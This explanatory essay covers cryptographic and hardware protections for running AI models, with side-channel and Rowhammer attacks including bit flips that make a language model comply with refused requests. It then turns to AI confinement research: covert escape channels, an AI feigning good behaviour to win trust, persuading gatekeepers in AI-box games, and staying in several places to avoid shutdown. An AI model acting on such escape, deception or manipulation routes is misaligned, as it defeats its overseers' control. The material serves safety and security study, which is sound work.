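Being readable hurts a player so much in matching pennies because one player's gain is always the other's loss. In many other situations, both sides can gain if each can show what it will do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players who can't see each other's plans both defect and get 1 point each.

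In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) let the players submit programs that can read each other. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace this idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3 points. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz proved that similar programs can sustain any achievable outcome of any game, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could limit that player to.

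This cooperation is fragile because it requires an exact copy, so one extra space in either program ends it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing texts, and so treat programs that act the same in the same way. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise does whatever the opponent would do against it. The unconditional cooperation keeps the two programs from simulating each other forever. With ε at 5 percent, two copies cooperate after about 20 levels of simulation on average. A program that always defects gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1, or 1.2 points, instead of 3.

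Language models can now write and read such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 84 percent of the time even when random strings replaced all the names in the code. In a second experiment, the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and saw the opponent's previous program before each rewrite. Programs written to deceive or simply to win exploited cooperative ones only moderately.

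Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used these scores to simulate which types would spread over time. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the purely self-interested type always won. Readable code allowed cooperation but did not ensure it. The programs also examined their opponents' code most in the first round and later relied more on past moves, so readable code may explain only part of the cooperation.

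Similar agents may be able to cooperate without reading each other's code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the universe. If two copies of one AI play the prisoner's dilemma, each can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate too. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning and recommend defecting, because neither choice causes the other. Meulemans and colleagues defend it for agents that really are alike, and prove that such agents settle into stable behavior if the true universe is among the possibilities the agents consider.

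Program equilibrium is little help to an agent whose opponent is its own host. In Tennenholtz's model, the players read each other's programs, but an agent usually can't read the machine that runs it. The agent therefore can't make its cooperation depend on what the host will do, and a self-interested host defects. The model also assumes that the shared computer runs every program exactly as submitted. A host that can overwrite code could show the other player a cooperative program and run a different one. The other player can therefore rely on the code it reads only if it has some assurance, independent of the host's word, that the same code will run.

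## Who can spy on or tamper with a running AI model, and what protects it?

When a company runs a language model on a rented server, the model is much like an embedded agent, because somebody else's machine carries out every step of its computation. The machine's operator is the most powerful potential attacker, but other customers may share the hardware, someone may be watching the network, and a technician or a thief may be able to open the case.

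A running model's weights are valuable to the company that trained it, while its prompts and outputs may contain users' secrets. The machine also holds the intermediate values the model computes while turning a prompt into an answer, and anyone who can read those may be able to work out the prompt.

| Who | What they can see | What they can alter |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's operator | Weights, prompts, outputs and intermediate values, unless something hides them | All of these, and whether the model runs at all |
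| Another customer on the same hardware | How quickly shared parts respond and, on some graphics cards, other customers' memory | On some graphics cards, bits of other customers' memory |
| Someone watching the network | The size and timing of encrypted messages | Whether and when messages arrive |
| Someone with physical access | Signals between chips, and the power the machine draws | The hardware itself, and whether it has power |

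### What encrypted traffic reveals

Chat services encrypt their traffic, but the usual methods hide only the content of messages, leaving their size and timing visible. An encrypted message is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. Language models produce one token at a time, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready, so "the" makes a shorter message than "jurisdiction". The sizes and delays form a side channel, an unintended leak of information.

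In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this side channel reveals what a conversation is about. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For every answer they recorded only the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted messages, then trained classifiers on this data to pick out the money-laundering conversations. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of the training data to test whether the classifiers had learned the topic and not just particular sentences.

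A classifier would score 100 percent if it ranked every money-laundering conversation above all the others. The best classifier scored above 97 percent on 17 of the 28 models. Scores were 82 to 84 percent on Google's Gemini models, which sent many tokens at once, and the lowest score was 71 percent, on one of Amazon's models.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that, if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations without any false alarms for 17 models. The test was too small to establish that there would be no false alarms. For several models, the projected share of correct alarms falls from 100 percent to 10.5 percent when the eavesdropper tries to find half of the targets. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated conversations would produce that figure, so the test set was probably about that size. Even if a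 test of 2,300 conversations has no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 13 in 10,000. At that rate, more than 98 percent of the eavesdropper's alarms would be false. Microsoft (2025) cautions that the precision figures are projections, limited by the amount and variety of the data. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the method outside the laboratory.

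Services can add text of random length to each message, send several tokens together, or insert fake messages. On OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, where these fixes helped less than on most models, each lowered the classifier's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 points, from about 98 percent. Fake messages also doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while several other companies declined or never replied. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service impractical to exploit.

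Lampson's enforcement rule would require sending messages of equal size at a fixed rate, which would hide much more but use more bandwidth and slow down the answers. The leak often comes from techniques that make the model faster. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them. Correct guesses arrive in groups, so the traffic reveals which parts of an answer were easy to guess. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an observer used these patterns to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. With the model's randomness set low, the observer was right more than 75 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent by chance.

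### Other users' prompts in a shared cache

A customer of the same service can learn about other people's prompts without watching their traffic. Processing a long prompt takes time, so services save the intermediate values and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same words. If all customers share this cache, a customer who gets a fast response can infer that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

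*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) describes how an attacker could recover a prompt one token at a time. Suppose a prompt contains a four-word secret, and each word could be any of 1,000. Guessing all four words at once could take a trillion attempts. If the attacker can use the cache to check each word separately, 4,000 attempts are enough.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then another sent a prompt with the same first 95 percent. The researchers compared 250 response times for these second prompts with 250 for prompts that nobody had sent before, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. They detected caching at eight services, seven of which shared the cache between unrelated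 accounts. At least five services made changes after the researchers notified them. The researchers used only their own prompts, so the audit showed that the leak existed but not how easily someone could reconstruct a stranger's text.

Giving each customer organization a separate cache closes the leak if the service can tell customers apart. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that contacted them directly. Fahey did find sharing when the accounts went through OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests on to many model providers. OpenRouter sent the requests under its own credentials, so each provider treated these users as one customer. Groq's usage reports showed a 100 percent cache hit rate between different users, and OpenAI's showed 4.8 percent. Response times revealed the sharing on Fireworks but did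 not meet Fahey's threshold for detecting it on Groq, so a timing test can miss a shared cache. Users who supplied their own credentials through OpenRouter had separate caches.

Separate caches slow the service because it must process the same text again for each customer. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that the typical wait for the first token was about 45 percent longer on a model with 14 billion parameters, and several times longer on smaller models under heavy load. Their alternative keeps the shared cache but counts how many different continuations people try after the same sensitive opening. Once the count passes a limit, the service delays its answers so that a cached prompt looks like a new one. This reduced the success rate of three known attacks nearly to that of guessing. But the service does not delay its answers to the first few attempts, so this defense protects a long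 secret much better than a yes-or-no fact.

*CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the strength of the leak depends on the length of the shared text, model size, system load and hardware. A service may therefore pass an audit under heavy load but fail one when the load is light.

### Memory errors on graphics processors

Another customer on the same hardware can sometimes change a model as well as observe it. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, with the cells in closely packed rows. A program that accesses one row rapidly can drain charge from neighboring rows and flip bits there, even if it has no permission to write to them. Researchers had studied this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade before anyone produced it on a separate graphics card.

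In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped eight bits in the memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a card common in workstations and also offered by cloud services. They then attacked five image-recognition models that another user was running on the same card. The damage depended on which bit of a weight they hit. These models stored each weight in 16 bits, including an exponent, which sets the number's scale, and a fraction. Flipping the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, while flipping the last bit of the fraction changes it to about 0.5005.

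Two of the four bit flips they tried hit the top bit of the exponent, which cut the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80 percent to less than 0.1 percent. The other two hit the fraction and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, but eight attempts were usually enough to destroy a model's accuracy. The experiment did not include language models. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler attack on language models, where at most 25 well-chosen flips make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

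Bit flips can also expose secrets. A graphics card's page tables record where each program's data is in memory, which keeps programs apart. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used flips in a page table to give an ordinary program access to all the memory on the card. The program could read another user's language model weights and encryption keys. It could also alter the code that other programs used for their calculations, which reduced a model's accuracy to zero without changing its weights. It also took control of the computer that contained the card.

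After the 2025 attack, Nvidia advised turning on error correction, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. Error correction stores extra bits with each small group of data, so the card can repair one wrong bit in the group and detect two. In the 2025 experiments, it slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 percent and used about 6.5 percent of the memory. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud services left it off by default.

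Error correction stopped the attacks known at the time, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) got past it. With error correction off, the new attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four models of card, compared with 16 in the first attack. With it on, the attack caused about one unrepairable error an hour on the A6000, and each error stopped every program on the card until someone reset the card. In rare cases, three bits flipped in the same group, and the card treated them as a single error, wrongly changed a fourth bit and kept running. Lin and colleagues used both kinds of error to take control of the host computer. The preparation took four days and the final step less than two minutes.

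With error correction on, the researchers demonstrated this takeover only on the A6000, because the cloud service that supplied the other three cards did not let them turn error correction on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that it worked on all four cards with error correction on. The researchers found no bit flips on the cards they tested with high-bandwidth memory, the type in most data-center cards for large AI models, but they warn that such cards could still be vulnerable to a stronger attack.

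Nvidia updated its advice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, owners should combine error correction with restrictions on what the card can reach in the host's memory, watch for unusual error counts, and use data-center cards where security matters most. Nvidia expects the memory restrictions to block or greatly limit a takeover of the host. They stopped the version of the attack that used two-bit errors, but not the one that used rarer three-bit errors. The Next Web reported that the researchers say a complete fix requires new hardware.

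### The malicious host problem

A cloud customer must exploit a hardware flaw to read someone else's weights, but the machine's operator can normally copy them from memory. Computer scientists studied the threat from a machine's operator in the 1990s, when many expected programs called mobile agents to travel between computers on their owners' behalf. These agents contained no language models. An agent might visit several airlines' computers to find a cheap flight, carrying its owner's highest acceptable price and the offers it had collected. A dishonest airline that ran the agent could read that price or delete a competitor's offer.

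In *Security for Mobile Agents*, Farmer, Guttman and Swarup pointed out that a mobile agent passes through machines its owner trusts to different degrees, and that each can change the agent's state so that it malfunctions later. Protecting an agent from a bad host seemed much harder than protecting a host from a bad agent, which was a familiar problem close to Lampson's. In 1998, most researchers believed that a program could not keep its computation private without tamper-resistant hardware, and many doubted that an agent could keep any secret, such as a key for signing documents.

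Sander and Tschudin disputed this in *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts* (1998), arguing that a host can carry out a program's steps without the steps revealing what they compute. They showed how to hide any program that computes a polynomial, using a type of encryption that lets anyone add encrypted numbers or multiply an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

Suppose an owner has a secret formula, 3x² + 5x + 2, and wants a host to apply it to the host's own number, x = 4. Writing E(n) for the encryption of n, the owner sends E(3), E(5) and E(2). The host multiplies the first by 16 and the second by 4, adds everything together and gets

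E(3 × 16 + 5 × 4 + 2) = E(70).

The owner decrypts this to 70. The host has learned neither the formula nor the result. The owner can work backward from 70 to x = 4, so this arrangement protects the program from the host but not the host's number from the owner.

The host can also cheat without breaking the encryption. If it adds an encrypted 1 at the end, the owner decrypts 71 and has no sign that anything is wrong. Sander and Tschudin showed that secrecy does not require special hardware, at least for polynomials. But secrecy does not ensure integrity, the assurance that nobody has altered a program, its data or its results.

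### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In 2009, Craig Gentry published the first method that could handle any computation instead of only certain formulas. Each operation in his method adds random error to the encrypted data, and too much error would make the data impossible to decrypt. He solved this with a procedure that reduces the error without revealing the data, so the calculation can continue indefinitely.

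With a language model, a user would encrypt a prompt and send it to a server, which would run the model on the encrypted prompt and return an encrypted answer that only the user could read. This hides the prompt, the answer and the intermediate values that depend on them. It does not hide when the user sends the prompt or, unless the user pads it, how long the prompt is. The server can still read the weights unless their owner encrypts them too, in which case whoever holds the key can read them.

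Homomorphic encryption makes a language model much slower to run. Most of the model's work is multiplication and addition, which the encryption handles relatively well, but other steps use functions that must be approximated with long polynomials. Moon and colleagues reported in *THOR* (2024) that one graphics processor needed about ten minutes to run BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters, on an encrypted text of 128 tokens. Without encryption, this takes a small fraction of a second. Current chat models are far larger, and they do a further round of computation for each token they write.

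With homomorphic encryption, an agent playing matching pennies against its host could also compute its choice from an encrypted seed, and the host would not know the choice until someone decrypted it. But the key can't be on the host's machine, or the host could use it. The agent therefore depends on someone elsewhere to decrypt its actions before they can have any effect. Some researchers have proposed this arrangement as a way to contain an AI.

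### Program obfuscation

An agent that must act on its own needs outputs that anyone can read. Obfuscation aims to provide these by scrambling the program's code so that it produces the same outputs but nobody can understand how it works. In the strongest version, called a virtual black box, someone who had the scrambled code could learn no more than someone who could only run the program on inputs of their choice.

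Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method can do this for every program. Their counterexample uses two programs containing the same long, random secrets, a and b. The first outputs b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise. The second takes a program as input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b. Anyone with the code of both can run the second on the first and get a 1, however well an obfuscator has scrambled them.

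If we replace the first program with one that always outputs 0, the same test gives 0. Someone who could only try inputs would almost never guess a, so they could not tell the replacement from the original. The code therefore reveals something that trying inputs does not. The two programs can be combined into one, so there are single programs that no method can turn into a virtual black box. The theorem does not rule out hiding particular programs, such as one that only checks a password.

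Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled version came from. For example, if one program computes x + x and another computes 2x, the scrambled code would not reveal which formula the programmer had used. Cryptographers have still built many other tools from this kind of obfuscation. Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate method in 2013, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published one based on assumptions that cryptographers already considered plausible.

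These methods are much too slow for a language model. Even a fast method would leave the program's behavior visible, because the host could run the program on any input, any number of times. For example, a host could collect millions of answers from an obfuscated language model and use them to train an imitation.

### Trusted hardware and the attacks on it

Because encrypted computation is so slow, companies that want to keep data from a machine's operator mostly use trusted execution environments, parts of a processor designed to keep a program's memory secret. The processor decrypts the data only inside the chip and encrypts whatever it sends to the memory outside. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what code is running.

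A clinic could use this to send patient records to a language model in someone else's data center. Before sending them, its software would ask for an attestation and check that a genuine chip had signed it and that the code was the version the clinic had approved. The clinic would have to trust the chip's maker but not, in principle, the data center's operator. The operator could still see when the clinic sent records and roughly how long they were, and might learn more from how the program used the memory and processor.

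Confidential computing is fast enough for everyday use. Zhu and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for most language model requests, and almost none for the largest models. It also prevents some of the memory attacks. Nvidia assigns a whole graphics processor to one protected customer, so no other customer's program can run next to the model and flip bits in its memory.

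In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on this hardware. Each used an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard. The first two, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. The third, TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, worked on DDR5, which the newest servers use. The researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), said they extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines.

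SC Media traces the weakness to deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same pattern. An observer who sees a pattern repeat knows that the data has repeated. If an address holds only a yes or a no, for instance, the observer can see every change between the two, and can read every value after learning what one pattern means.

An attacker with a stolen attestation key could sign a statement that an unprotected computer was secure. The clinic's check would succeed, and its software would send the patient records to a machine whose operator could read them. Nvidia's protection for graphics processors relies on the Intel or AMD processor that controls them, so the researchers could also run AI workloads without any protection while the attestation still appeared valid.

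According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes about three minutes but requires both physical access and control of the operating system's kernel. A burglar or a remote hacker would rarely have both, but a data center's operator normally does, and this hardware is supposed to keep the operator out.

Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reports that both companies consider physical attacks outside the range of threats their products are meant to resist, and SC Media reports that neither plans a fix. They had not promised to stop such attacks, so a customer who relies on an attestation also needs some other reason to believe that nobody has physically tampered with the machine, such as guards, cameras or a contract. The hardware is still useful against dishonest employees who can log in to a server but can't open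 it, and against hackers who have broken in over the network.

### Proofs that a computation was correct

A customer may worry less about secrecy than about getting the model they paid for. A company could charge for a large model and run a smaller, cheaper one, and customers might not be able to tell from the answers. The customer could check by repeating the whole computation, but would then have little reason to pay the company. A better method would check the result with much less computation.

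Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple way to check the result of such a multiplication. To check a claim that A × B = C, the customer picks a random column of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. For large matrices, this takes far less work than multiplying A by B.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a dishonest server returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If the customer picks r = (1, 1), then B × r is (11, 15) and A × (B × r) is (41, 93). C × r is (41, 94), so the customer detects the error. If the customer picks r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the customer misses the error. When each number in r is 0 or 1 at random, a wrong answer passes at most half the time,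 so it passes 20 independent checks less than once in a million times. The server must commit to its answer before it sees r, or it could choose an error that r does not reveal.

In this check, the customer has to know both matrices, including the model's weights. Zero-knowledge proofs remove that requirement. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then send each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it, which reveals nothing else about the weights. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, and that the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. That is too slow for every message in a conversation but could be practical for occasional inspections, if the company can't predict which answers a customer will ask it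 to prove.

A proof of this kind hides the company's weights from the customer, but the machine's operator still sees the weights, the prompt and the answer. It also shows only that the committed model produced the answer, not that the model is good. If someone corrupted the weights before the company committed to them, every proof would still be valid.

It takes less computation to run the same request on a second, trusted machine and compare the results, as in the checks for hidden data in a model's answers. In the 1990s, researchers on mobile agents had the similar idea of comparing an agent's state on its return with the state an honest host would have produced. This doubles the computation for each request checked, and the customer needs a reason to trust the second machine.

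### Secrecy, integrity and the off switch

The table compares the four defenses when the attacker is the machine's operator.

| Defense | Does it hide data from the operator? | Does it expose a wrong result? | Cost for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | No | About 10 minutes for a small model (2024) |
| Obfuscation | It hides how the program works, but not what it does | No | No practical method |
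| Trusted execution environment | Yes, unless someone breaks the hardware | Yes, unless someone breaks the hardware | Usually less than 7 percent |
| Proof of correct computation | No | Yes | Up to 15 minutes for a medium-sized model (2024) |

Of the four protections, only trusted hardware provides both secrecy and integrity with little enough overhead for companies to use it on every request. It is also the only one that an operator with cheap electronics has defeated. Combining homomorphic encryption with proofs would provide both without special hardware, but the server would have to prove that it had performed the encrypted computation correctly. That computation is much longer than the unencrypted one, so the overheads of encryption and proof would multiply.

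None of these defenses can force the operator to run the program. Encryption limits what the operator can learn, and proofs make false results harder to pass off as correct. The operator can still switch the program off, run it very slowly, or never deliver its messages. Doing so violates neither guarantee, because the operator learns nothing and reports no false result. Mathematics can't prevent this, because the program advances only if a physical machine carries out each step.

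An operator can also restart a program from an old saved copy. The copy is genuine, so its encryption and signatures are valid, but the program has lost everything that happened since it was saved. To detect this, the program needs a record outside the operator's control, such as a counter that only goes up, kept on another machine. The lost work can be recovered only if someone else has kept a newer copy.

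A program's only real protection against being switched off is to run in several places. If three operators each have a 10 percent chance of stopping it, and they decide independently, the chance that all three stop it is 0.1 percent. But every extra copy gives another operator an opportunity to attack the program's secrets, and the operators' decisions aren't independent if one company or government can give orders to all three. Anyone who controls every machine an AI runs on can therefore stop it, even if they can't read any of its intermediate values.

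## Why was confinement proposed for advanced AI, and what were the objections?

The host's power over a program is a threat to a company that rents a server, but it looks useful to people who worry about what the program might do. Around 2010, several researchers thought AI might become far more capable than humans, and they suggested keeping such an AI on an isolated computer, at least until they knew whether it was safe. They had in mind a "singularity", which the philosopher David Chalmers defines in *The Singularity* as a rapid increase to superintelligence (intelligence far above the human level) as each generation of AI creates a more intelligent one.

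In a 2009 talk, Chalmers suggested making the singularity "leakproof". According to the blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he would create AIs only in simulated worlds, give them no input from outside and go slowly. He would also allow no "red pills", named after the pill that shows the hero of the film *The Matrix* that his world is a simulation. People could watch the AIs, but the AIs must not be able to tell how people reacted, because they might use those reactions to persuade someone to let them out.

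Chalmers did not think anyone could fully achieve this ideal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his remark that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". People gain nothing from running the simulated world unless they can watch it, and watching it lets information out.

### Lampson's problem with a cleverer program

In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treated Chalmers's ideal as a new case of Lampson's problem. He defined the AI confinement problem as keeping an AI in an environment where it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the people in charge authorize it. An AI that exchanges information without authorization has escaped, even if its code never leaves the machine.

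Lampson wanted to protect a customer's data, so he let a confined program return any result to the customer and put no limit on what the customer told it. Yampolskiy wanted to protect everyone from the program, so his definition covers information going in as well as out, including what passes between the program and the person questioning it.

Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* lists Lampson's four rules as "Laws of Confinement" and gives new examples of the channels. A text terminal is a legitimate channel, and a processor's cooling fan is a covert one, because an AI that controlled the fan could send Morse code. The rules are harder to enforce if the confined program may be cleverer than the people confining it. An AI might discover new channels during its confinement, while Lampson's service could use only those its owner had thought of. The service also needed an outside partner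 who knew the code, but an AI without one can try to recruit the person who reads its answers. Masking what the AI writes on the terminal would be as impractical as masking an agent's emails.

The writer Vernor Vinge added an objection about speed. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its keepers. For each second a keeper spent on an answer, the prisoner would have the equivalent of more than eleven days to plan its next move. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) quote Vinge's view that "confinement is intrinsically impractical" and agree that it is no long-term solution. Yampolskiy hoped only to give researchers "a little more time" to find one.

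His protocol sorts communication with the AI into levels by how much information passes. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes such a scheme, in which higher levels restrict input and output more tightly. Operators start at a high level and relax the limits step by step until the AI can communicate as much as they need. But an AI that wants a freer channel has a reason to behave well at the strict levels. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, warned in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* that an AI with hidden goals might deceive its operators in this way to gain their trust.

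At the strict end, Yampolskiy would ask only "safe questions", which people could answer without the AI if they had enough time. In his example, a scientist has two possible cancer cures that look equally promising, and each would take three years to test. The AI uses one bit to indicate which to test first. If it picks wrong, people still get a cure, but three years later.

Yampolskiy compared the AI's answer to a lucky guess, which can save time but can't change the outcome. The comparison holds only if the AI is honest. A scientist who tossed a coin would find the cure after four and a half years on average. An honest AI that knew the answer would reduce this to three years, and a hostile one could raise it to six. The method's main advantage is that it limits the damage a hostile AI can do. Its main drawback is that people must do most of the work before they can ask. The scientist must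 first find both cures and be right that they don't differ in any other way that matters.

### An AI that only answers questions

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford worked out a less restrictive arrangement called Oracle AI. An oracle only answers questions in text, and has no robots or other means of acting on the world. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to their 2012 paper, describes safeguards that limit the oracle's abilities, check its behavior or shape its motives.

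The physical safeguards are deliberately crude, because an oracle might outwit an advanced electronic lock but can't break through a wall. The machine sits in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, surrounded by explosives and buried in a concrete bunker. The keepers can also run the oracle in nested virtual machines and reset it after each run, which prevents some long-term plans. Limiting the information it receives helps less, because any question reveals something about the people asking, and nobody can calculate how much a superintelligence would infer from it.

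To check for lies, the keepers ask only questions they could eventually answer themselves, and they thoroughly test a random sample of the oracle's answers. They choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so it can't tell which answers they will test. With a sample of 1,000, an oracle that lied in 0.3 percent of its answers would avoid detection only about 5 percent of the time. But an oracle that lied once in 10,000 answers would avoid detection about 90 percent of the time, and one well-chosen lie might be enough to do harm.

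The keepers could also put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate. A lie would fool the keepers only if every oracle told it. The check is weaker if the oracles are similar, because they might settle on the same lie without contact, as Schroeder de Witt's agents settle on the same damaging fact. The keepers could test an early system by putting a tempting prize somewhere forbidden, but a superintelligent system would recognize the trap.

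Safeguards based on the oracle's motives depend on concepts that are hard to define. For example, an instruction to stay in the box has to allow the oracle to give off waste heat but forbid it to build a laser and burn a hole in the wall. The instruction also has to cover copies of the oracle and programs that merely behave like it. Human feedback can teach such concepts without exact definitions, but it also gives the oracle practice in manipulation by teaching it which answers please the people who reward it.

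Even with all these safeguards, an oracle could recommend a brilliant technology with an undetectable flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared to switch it off. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls the review of safeguards "a generally discouraging exercise" but still prefers oracles to AIs that act freely. Communists and libertarians would disagree about what an autonomous AI should do, but could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. This makes a safe oracle easier to specify, but the paper concedes that giving an oracle a provably safe goal is not much simpler than giving one to any other AI.

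### The human reader as a channel

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly confined AI can affect the world through its answers. People ask questions because they intend to act on the answers, so a useful answer changes the world whether or not the AI is honest.

The keepers can reduce the danger by allowing shorter answers, but they then learn less.

| Permitted answer | Bits per answer | What people can get from it | What a hostile AI can do with it |
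|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| "Yes", "no" or "undetermined" | 1.6 | A choice between two existing plans | Pick the worse plan |
| A probability to three decimal places | About 10 | An estimate of a risk they already know about | Mislead them about the risk, or pass a short message |
| A page of text | 24,000 | A new plan | Persuade, bargain or threaten |
| A computer program | Often millions | A plan and the means to carry it out | Act on any computer that runs the program |

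Short answers also add up. A hundred three-way answers a day come to about 58,000 bits in a year, or more than two pages of text. To spell out a message, the oracle would have to give some false answers, which random testing might reveal. It would also have to remember its place in the message, so resetting it after each answer would help. But a single bit can still do a lot of harm if it answers the wrong question, as with the insurer and the patient's record.

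*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* proposes two designs. A low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a list of answers people already believe to be safe. A counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only if nobody reads its answer. After the oracle answers and shuts down, a random draw decides whether people see the answer. Usually they do, and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, and a machine later compares it with what happened and gives the reward. The oracle therefore has no reason to write anything that would influence a reader.

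Health officials could ask a counterfactual oracle how many people will catch influenza next winter. Its answer would describe a winter in which nobody had seen the forecast, so officials who saw it could try to lower the number. They could ask it for a vaccine design only if they had an automatic way to score designs. The protection comes from the oracle's goal rather than the box, so it fails if training produces an oracle with a goal other than the reward.

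### The AI-box role-plays

The best-known evidence that readers are a weak point comes from a game in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers who played its gatekeeper. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports that he persuaded three of five to release him, although they would have received $10 for refusing. LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* adds that the gatekeepers had approached Yudkowsky and had to listen for at least two hours. Justin Corwin ran another 26 trials, without a time limit, with people he had approached.

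These games are weak evidence about how often real keepers would give in. Three successes in five is consistent with a true rate from about 15 to 95 percent. The gatekeepers were not a random sample, and they knew that releasing a person pretending to be an AI would cost them $10 and harm nobody. Yudkowsky also kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check whether his arguments would work outside a game. The results may also understate the danger, since a superintelligence could be more persuasive than Yudkowsky and offer a real reward. The games do show that a sensible person can be talked into giving in.

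A laboratory could also organize its staff better than the game allows. The Future of Life Institute suggested repeating the experiment with a record of the strategies used, screening operators, staging false alarms, and requiring two people to approve critical decisions. Babcock and colleagues note that few people need to deal with a confined AI, so a laboratory can select and train them carefully. But an AI might also reach untrained people, for instance through a message hidden in an image or in the pattern of its power use. Someone who doesn't know the risks might then release it by plugging in a cable.

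### What a container has to do

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy moved the discussion from bunkers to ordinary software in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches people at most mental tasks. They expected researchers to test such a system before using it, and wanted containers that would make the tests both safe and trustworthy. Babcock's slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* list what a container should guarantee:

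- Only the intended code runs, and only where the researchers want it.
- The AI has no unexpected inputs or outputs.
- Logs and debugging information are accurate.
- Tripwires, which stop the AI if it does something suspicious, work reliably.
- Researchers can repeat a run exactly.
- A reset removes everything left over from the previous run.
- Tests do not affect one another.

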